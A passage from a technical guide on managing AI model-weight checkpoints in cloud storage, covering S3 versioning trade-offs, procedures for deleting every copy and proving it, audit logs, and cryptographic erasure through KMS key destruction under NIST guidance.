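The last two cases deserve most of a security team's attention. No incident of this kind at a frontier laboratory has been published, so there is no good basis for estimating how likely such a theft is.

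### The case for keeping old versions

AWS presents versioning as a way to recover from accidental deletions, overwrites and application failures. A cleanup script with the wrong prefix could delete every checkpoint of a run in minutes. In a versioned bucket, an administrator can restore all of them the same day.

Without versioning, the loss could be expensive. At the earlier hypothetical computing price, a day of training costs $192,000, while keeping a week of old versions costs about $27,000 a month. On those figures, versioning is worth paying for even if such a mistake is unlikely, though a team that keeps recent checkpoints elsewhere benefits less from it.

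Versioning also limits the damage from an intruder trying to destroy a model. With the narrow policy above, someone who takes over the training job can overwrite or hide its checkpoints but can't permanently delete the old versions. An administrator has to notice the attack and restore those versions before the lifecycle rule removes them. An intruder with `s3:*` can destroy every version, so protecting against a stolen administrator account also requires Object Lock or a backup in an account with different credentials.

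In its newer list of controls, RAND recommends regular backups of weights and includes model theft among the threats they reduce. This is hard to justify, because a backup helps after someone has destroyed or tampered with a model, but it doesn't prevent theft and gives a thief another copy to look for.

### BMW's decision to turn versioning off

BMW turned off versioning for some of its automated-driving data, which helped its existing lifecycle system clear storage faster. AWS explains in a post about the project that versioning had required BMW to keep deletion-marked data for at least a day before it expired. A single test vehicle can produce tens of terabytes a day, so even a one-day delay can keep a lot of data in storage.

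AWS doesn't say how much this change saved. The project also removed nearly 30 percent of the account's data and storage costs, but that came from deleting unused results that BMW had cached to avoid repeating earlier processing.

BMW made this decision for cost and speed, not security, but the same reasoning applies to routine checkpoints. Losing cached results means running the processing again, and losing a recent checkpoint means repeating some training. Either loss is tolerable if the team has something earlier to start from. The reasoning doesn't apply to the final weights or to original recordings from a road test. A team that copies BMW's decision also has to delete existing old versions, because suspending versioning leaves them in place.

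### Two ways to keep recovery without keeping everything

A team can put its rotating checkpoints in an unversioned bucket and copy occasional milestones to a versioned one. Or it can use versioning everywhere and expire old versions after a few days. For the 60-day run, assuming that the team saves a full milestone every week, the two designs compare as follows:

| | Unversioned bucket plus milestones | Versioned bucket, seven-day expiry |
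|---|---|---|
| Data near the end of the run | 42 TB of recent checkpoints and 112 TB of milestones | 42 TB visible and about 1,180 TB hidden |
| Rotated checkpoints still recoverable | None | 84 to 96 |
| Loss if a script deletes all recent checkpoints | Up to a week of training, about $1.3 million | None, if someone notices within a week |
| Likely result of a mistake in the setup | Lost training time | Old weights that nobody knows about |

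Expiring old versions everywhere is simpler because one rule covers the whole bucket, and even the newest checkpoint is recoverable. However, a wrong filter, a disabled rule or a failed replica can stop expiration without causing an error. Shortening the retention period to one day would leave far fewer hidden checkpoints, but a mistake made on Friday evening might be permanent by Monday.

With separate buckets, a rotated checkpoint is gone as soon as the job deletes it, and no lifecycle rule is needed. The team can reduce the possible loss by saving milestones more often. Daily milestones would limit the loss to about $192,000 of training, but keeping them all would take up 840 TB by the end of the run.

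The training job should be able to upload to the milestone bucket but not delete from it. The job could still overwrite a milestone, so the versioned bucket should keep old versions for longer than a week, perhaps 30 or 90 days. This costs little because milestones rarely change.

The rotating bucket has to be a new one. S3 can't replicate it, and it will fail the Security Hub check that requires versioning. The team should record why it is an exception and exclude it from any script that turns versioning on automatically.

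For a frontier model, separate buckets for milestone and rotating checkpoints are usually the better choice. In a rotating bucket, versioning mostly keeps checkpoints that the team meant to delete, while a few milestones provide most of the recovery value with far fewer copies to guard. Expiring old versions everywhere suits a team that can't reliably keep the two kinds of checkpoint apart or can't accept repeating even a day of training.

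## Deleting every copy and proving it

A permanent delete removes one version from one bucket. To destroy a model's weights, a team has to delete every version in every bucket that holds a copy. An upload or replica that arrives after the deletion can leave a new copy in storage.

### The order of the steps

On S3, the full procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the destination of every replication rule, including buckets that earlier rules used. Then stop the training job, replication and any script that copies the files elsewhere.
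2. Turn on CloudTrail data events for every bucket involved, if anyone may later ask for proof.
3. List all versions, delete markers and unfinished uploads in the source bucket and each destination, and save the lists.
4. Permanently delete every version by its ID, first in the source bucket and then in the destinations. Remove the delete markers and abort the unfinished uploads.
5. Wait for any soft-delete window to end.
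6. List everything again.

If a job is still saving checkpoints, the list from step 3 will be out of date by the time anyone uses it. A copying script can put a file back an hour after the team deletes it. Replication can do the same, because a replica sometimes arrives up to 48 hours after the upload. By then, the team may already have emptied the destination. Deleting from the source first helps, since S3 can't copy a version that no longer exists.

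The team has to make its lists of object versions before deleting any, because once the source versions are gone, it can no longer look up their IDs or replication status in the source bucket. An S3 replica has the same version ID as its original, so the source list also works as a checklist for each destination.

In step 4, deleting the data before the markers is safer, because if a script crashes after removing only a marker, an old version becomes current again. The cleanup script in CoreWeave's guide to removing unused data avoids this by deleting a key's marker and all its versions in one pass.

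One request can delete up to 1,000 versions or markers, so deleting a 27,000-file checkpoint with a marker on each file takes at least 54. CoreWeave warns that a request can return the status code 200, which normally means success, even when some of its deletions fail. The script has to check a separate error list for these failures.

The team has to delete backups as well as replicas. AWS notes that customers may be able to use AWS Backup, a separate service, to recover objects that a lifecycle rule has expired. The team also has to clear the local disks and parallel file systems where the training job first saved its checkpoints.

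For a bucket with millions of objects, AWS suggests using lifecycle rules with all four deletion actions instead of a script. This is less work, but the team can't control the exact date of deletion, and the rules leave a weaker record than explicit delete requests.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory decides to destroy a model whose weights are a single 2 TB file, `release/weights`. The training job saved the file three times, so the source bucket holds versions A, B and C. A replica bucket in another region holds the same three. An engineer also copied C to a Google Cloud bucket with the default settings of seven days of soft delete and no versioning. That makes seven copies, or 14 TB.

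| Time (UTC) | Step | Recoverable copies left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June, 09:00 | Stop the job and replication, and turn on logging | 7 (14 TB) |
| 1 June, 09:30 | List all three buckets | 7 (14 TB) |
| 1 June, 10:00 | Delete the Google copy, which starts its seven-day window | 7 (14 TB) |
| 1 June, 10:30 | Permanently delete A, B and C from the source bucket | 4 (8 TB) |
| 1 June, 11:00 | Permanently delete A, B and C from the replica bucket | 1 (2 TB) |
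| 3 June, 11:00 | List both S3 buckets again, in case a replica arrived late | 1 (2 TB) |
| 8 June, 10:00 | Google's soft-delete window ends | 0 |
| 9 June, 10:00 | List all three buckets again, including soft-deleted objects | 0 |

The last recoverable copy is gone on 8 June. The team deletes the Google copy first because it has the longest wait, and finishes the S3 work during that week. If the team had waited until after the 3 June check to delete the Google copy, the final date would have been 10 June.

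The team could finish on 1 June by turning off soft delete in the Google bucket before deleting the file, since Google Cloud applies the change only to later deletions. Turning it off also leaves the bucket's other files without that protection, so this approach is best for a bucket that holds nothing else of value.

If the team instead sent a simple delete to the source bucket and relied on a 30-day lifecycle rule, version C would stay until at least 2 July. Versioning on the Google bucket or an Object Lock on the replica bucket could delay the final date further.

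After 8 June, nobody can restore the file through the laboratory's Google account, but traces may remain in Google's systems for longer. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Google white paper from 2018 gave about two months for deletion from active systems and six months for backups, so traces could remain until about December.

These traces should be unreadable. Google Cloud also deletes the encryption keys for customers' data in Cloud Storage, which is called cryptographic erasure, so it doesn't have to overwrite every block first. *The future of media sanitization at Google* (Pescitelli, 2025) announced that from November 2025 Google would start to rely on this method for whole drives too, instead of overwriting them. Customers can't inspect the drives, so they have to trust the provider on this.

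### CoreWeave's workflow for unused files

The laboratory in the example knew exactly which file it wanted to destroy. CoreWeave's guide is for teams that don't yet know which files they can safely delete, and whose originals are stored somewhere else. It has four stages:

1. **Identify.** A script reads an inventory report and picks out current objects that nobody has read for, say, 90 days.
2. **Quarantine.** The script tags these objects and leaves them in place for a buffer period, such as 30 days. If anyone reads one, its last-read date changes.
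3. **Delete.** The script turns on versioning and checks a new inventory report. It drops any object that someone has read in the meantime and sends simple deletes for the rest.
4. **Clean up.** After a recovery period, such as another 30 days, a script permanently deletes the old versions and markers by ID. It skips any key that someone has restored or created again.

With those settings, a checkpoint last read on 1 January would be gone around 31 May at the earliest. For the last 30 days it would be a hidden copy, but one the team has listed and plans to remove.

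The workflow would miss many of the hidden checkpoints described in earlier sections. Its first stage considers only current objects, so it skips files that checkpoint rotation has already put behind delete markers. It also skips objects with no last-read date, which may include checkpoints that nobody has ever read. CoreWeave calls the last-read dates approximate because the access logs used to produce them occasionally lose events.

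The guide doesn't include a step for turning versioning off again. If the bucket was unversioned before, any training job that shares it would from then on hide its old checkpoints instead of deleting them.

CoreWeave advises using something other than the cleanup script in its guide if a team needs auditable proof of when it deleted the data. The timing depends on someone running the script, and the guide doesn't set up a log of what the script does. CoreWeave recommends a lifecycle rule for legal deadlines, but on S3 that isn't ideal for a strict deadline because AWS gives no maximum delay for lifecycle deletions. A team with a fixed deadline on S3 should send the permanent deletes itself and leave time to retry any that fail.

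### Rewind's removal of 60 billion objects

The backup company Rewind found that about a third of its 10.5 petabytes (PB) in S3 was duplicate data, mostly product images from online stores. *How we removed 60 billion objects from S3 without breaking the bank* (Khinda and Pham) describes how the company deleted the duplicates while its backup service kept running.

Rewind considered three methods:

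| Method | Estimated or actual result |
|---|---|
| Tag every duplicate and let a lifecycle rule delete them | About $315,000, nearly all of it for the tagging requests |
| Adapt its existing program for deleting former customers' data | Close to a year |
| Split an inventory report into lists of 1,000 objects and process them in parallel | $2,560, with about 20 days of deleting |

The company chose the third option. S3 doesn't charge for delete requests, so the company paid for inventory reports, list preparation and computing time. The program processed 60 million lists and slowed down whenever S3 signaled that requests were arriving too fast.

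The engineers couldn't undo a permanent delete, so they made two passes. In the first, they sent simple deletes, which took about 14 days. They then waited roughly two weeks, made spot checks and asked the support team to watch for customers reporting errors. In the second pass, they permanently deleted the versions in six days, averaging about 116,000 a second.

By that standard, even a badly neglected checkpoint bucket is a small job. The 717 hidden checkpoints in the earlier 60-day run consist of about 19.4 million files. According to Khinda and Pham, S3 can handle about 3,500 deletions a second in one partition, an internal division of a bucket. At that rate, removing the old versions would take about an hour and a half, and removing their markers would take another hour and a half.

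The two-week pause is worth copying when a team is deleting old checkpoints to save money and might have chosen some by mistake. It is harder to justify for a model a laboratory considers dangerous, because the weights stay recoverable during the pause. In that case, the team should check what it has chosen before the first delete.

Rewind's other cleanup program lists old versions before deleting them. The leftover markers later made this listing very slow, because S3 had to go through huge numbers of them to find any actual data. A team that removes its markers along with the versions avoids this delay in its final check.

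Khinda and Pham report 3.5 PB of duplicates before the project but only 3.1 PB removed. The difference may be one of units, since 3.5 PB in powers of 1,000 is about 3.1 PB in powers of 1,024. The gap hardly matters for a project meant to save money, but a team trying to prove that it has destroyed a model should compare lists of version IDs instead of total sizes, because 0.4 PB could hold a great many copies of the weights.

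### What the records can prove

When data events are turned on, CloudTrail gives the best record of a permanent delete. If a program deletes many objects in one request, AWS logs an event for the request and another for each object. Customers can leave out the events for individual objects, but a team that wants proof should keep them. These events don't appear on CloudTrail's Event history page, as AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail Event history?* explains, so an auditor has to search the log files.

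If a lifecycle rule deleted the weights, CloudTrail's object-level log has no entry for the deletion, however the team set up logging. According to AWS, CloudTrail records requests that arrive at S3's public addresses, whereas lifecycle rules use internal ones. The exception is directory buckets, a type of S3 bucket built for speed, where lifecycle rules delete through the public interface. For these buckets, AWS's *Troubleshooting S3 Lifecycle issues for directory buckets* suggests checking CloudTrail for denied attempts.

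In ordinary buckets, server access logs record lifecycle actions. The entry `S3.EXPIRE.OBJECT` means that S3 permanently deleted an object, while `S3.CREATE.DELETEMARKER` means that it only added a delete marker. An auditor could easily mistake the second for proof of deletion. AWS delivers these logs only on a best-effort basis, so a missing entry doesn't show that the action never happened. S3 can also send a notification for each lifecycle expiration if someone has set this up beforehand.

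| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail data events | Who deleted an object and when | Lifecycle deletions in ordinary buckets, or anything before logging began |
| Server access logs | Requests and lifecycle deletions that S3 logged | That the log is complete |
| Inventory report | Which versions a bucket held at one moment | Later uploads or unfinished ones |
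| Version listing | The same, but without waiting for a report | Later uploads or unfinished ones |
| Deletion of the S3 bucket itself | That no versions remained in it | Copies made before then |

The last row is useful for a bucket that holds only one model, and CloudTrail records bucket deletions by default. On Google Cloud, deleting a bucket is weaker evidence because soft delete applies to buckets too, so a user can restore the bucket and its contents until the soft-delete period ends.

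If the team needs proof of deletion, it should delete each version by its ID rather than wait for a lifecycle rule. It can then compare the list of versions from before the deletion, a CloudTrail event for each version, and an empty version list afterward. Together, these are strong evidence that the versions are gone from that bucket and a good indication of when they were deleted.

Logs and search results can't rule out a copy in a bucket that nobody listed, because they cover only the places an administrator chose to log or search. A researcher may have copied the weights to a test account two years earlier, for example. If CloudTrail data events have been on since the first upload, the team can look up everyone who has read or copied the file. The team still has to ask those people what they did with it, because CloudTrail can't follow a file after someone downloads it.

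The team can also search for the data itself. Rewind found its duplicates through the ETag, a short code that S3 calculates for each object and can include in inventory reports. Before deleting the weights, a laboratory could note the file's ETag and exact size, then look for them in reports on all its other buckets. For large files, the ETag also depends on how the software split the upload into parts, so the size may be a better way to find copies. Searching by either would miss weights saved in a different format or split into smaller files.

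The team can therefore honestly say only that it deleted every copy it knew of by a certain date, and that specific searches found no others. How much assurance this gives depends on how well the laboratory tracked its copies beforehand, which is a good reason to keep the kind of registry in the EU's code of practice.

### Destroying the encryption key

A team can make weights unrecoverable without deleting them by destroying the key needed to decrypt them. On AWS, S3 usually encrypts the file with a data key, and a second key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) encrypts the data key. Without the KMS key, nobody can recover the data key or read the file. Destroying one KMS key can therefore make thousands of terabytes of old versions unreadable, including any that the team failed to list.

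A team that wants to make the weights unreadable by deleting their encryption key has to plan for this before the first upload. AWS lets customers delete only the KMS keys they manage themselves. S3's default encryption uses keys that AWS owns, so customers can't delete them.

AWS also requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before it deletes a KMS key. The default is 30 days, and the actual wait can be up to 24 hours longer. The key is unusable during the wait, but anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion and make the weights readable again. A service that has already unlocked a data key may also keep working until it next needs the KMS key. After the wait ends, nobody can recover the key, including AWS.

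If the laboratory in the example had scheduled its source key for deletion on 1 June, the source copies would have become unrecoverable on 8 or 9 June with the shortest waiting period, and on 1 or 2 July with the default one. Permanently deleting the three versions took minutes, so destroying the key is slower for copies that the team can find and delete.

Its scope is also narrower than it may seem:

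- **A replica can survive.** S3 can encrypt a replica with a different key at the destination. Destroying the source key then leaves the replica perfectly readable.
- **So can a download.** When an authorized user reads a file, S3 decrypts it first. The engineer's copy in Google Cloud doesn't depend on the AWS key at all.
- **A shared key takes everything with it.** If live checkpoints use the same key, destroying it makes them unreadable too. KMS doesn't keep a record of which files a key has encrypted, so the team has to work this out from past usage.

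A company that uses one key for a whole bucket or department can't destroy that key just to erase one old model. Giving each model or training run its own key solves this, but only for files uploaded after the change.

Some companies use multi-Region keys, which are linked copies of one key in several AWS regions. To destroy the main key, a team must first delete all the linked copies, and the main key's waiting period starts only when the last copy is gone. Each of the two waits is at least 7 days and 30 by default, so the process takes at least 14 days, or 60 with the default setting. Deleting just one linked copy achieves little, because an administrator can recreate it from the main key.

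AWS warns that backups of CloudHSM, its dedicated security hardware, may still contain a deleted key. A team that keeps its keys there has to find and delete those backups as well.

Key destruction is most useful where ordinary deletion doesn't work. Object Lock, for example, protects the stored version but not the KMS key. A laboratory that has locked the wrong checkpoints could destroy the key that encrypts them, leaving unreadable files in the bucket until the lock expires. It should first check that no law or contract requires it to keep the contents readable.

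### When key destruction counts as erasure

The main American reference on erasing data is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2), from NIST, the US government's standards agency. It replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. It defines sanitization as making access to data infeasible for a given level of effort, and it includes new guidance on cryptographic erasure.

The guidelines divide sanitization into three methods. "Clear" protects against simple recovery attempts, "purge" protects against advanced laboratory techniques, and "destroy" also makes the storage device unusable. NIST's glossary entry *CE* classifies cryptographic erasure as a purge technique, provided it makes recovering the decrypted data infeasible. Destroying an encryption key can therefore count as proper erasure under the current edition.

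The July 2025 draft, by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), explains why this matters for cloud storage. Customers have no direct access to the drives, so cryptographic erasure "may be the only viable option" for purging their data. The draft also sets out conditions, which NIST reorganized and expanded in the final edition. Applied to model weights, the main ones are:

- The team encrypted all the data before storing it. If someone uploaded the weights first and turned on encryption later, destroying the key isn't enough.
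- The team destroys every copy of the key. A backup key in a safe or with another company could make the weights readable again.
- The encryption is strong. BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, gives the final edition's minimum as 128-bit security strength.

KMS keys are a difficult case because they are stored outside the bucket. NIST's notice about the final edition mentions new guidance on when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable". The argument for accepting a key is reasonable if AWS generated it for one model and it never left KMS, but much weaker if the laboratory created the key itself and may still have a copy.

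NIST refers readers to the IEEE 2883 standard for specific methods. *Storage Security Shake Up*, a presentation by the storage industry association SNIA, lists a companion guide for cloud and virtual storage, IEEE 2883.2, as still in development.

Read literally, the NSA's guidance is stricter because it calls for deletion without any remnants, and destroying a key leaves the encrypted file in place. Where possible, a laboratory should both destroy the key and delete the file, so that each step covers mistakes in the other. It can schedule the key for deletion and permanently delete the file's versions during the waiting period.

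Destroying the key also leaves a record in CloudTrail, which logs one entry when someone schedules the deletion and another when KMS carries it out. NIST's guidelines call for a certificate of sanitization. According to BitRaser, this certificate includes the device's manufacturer, model and serial number, which a cloud customer doesn't know. A laboratory could instead record the bucket names, version IDs, key identifier and dates, along with the name of the person who checked them.
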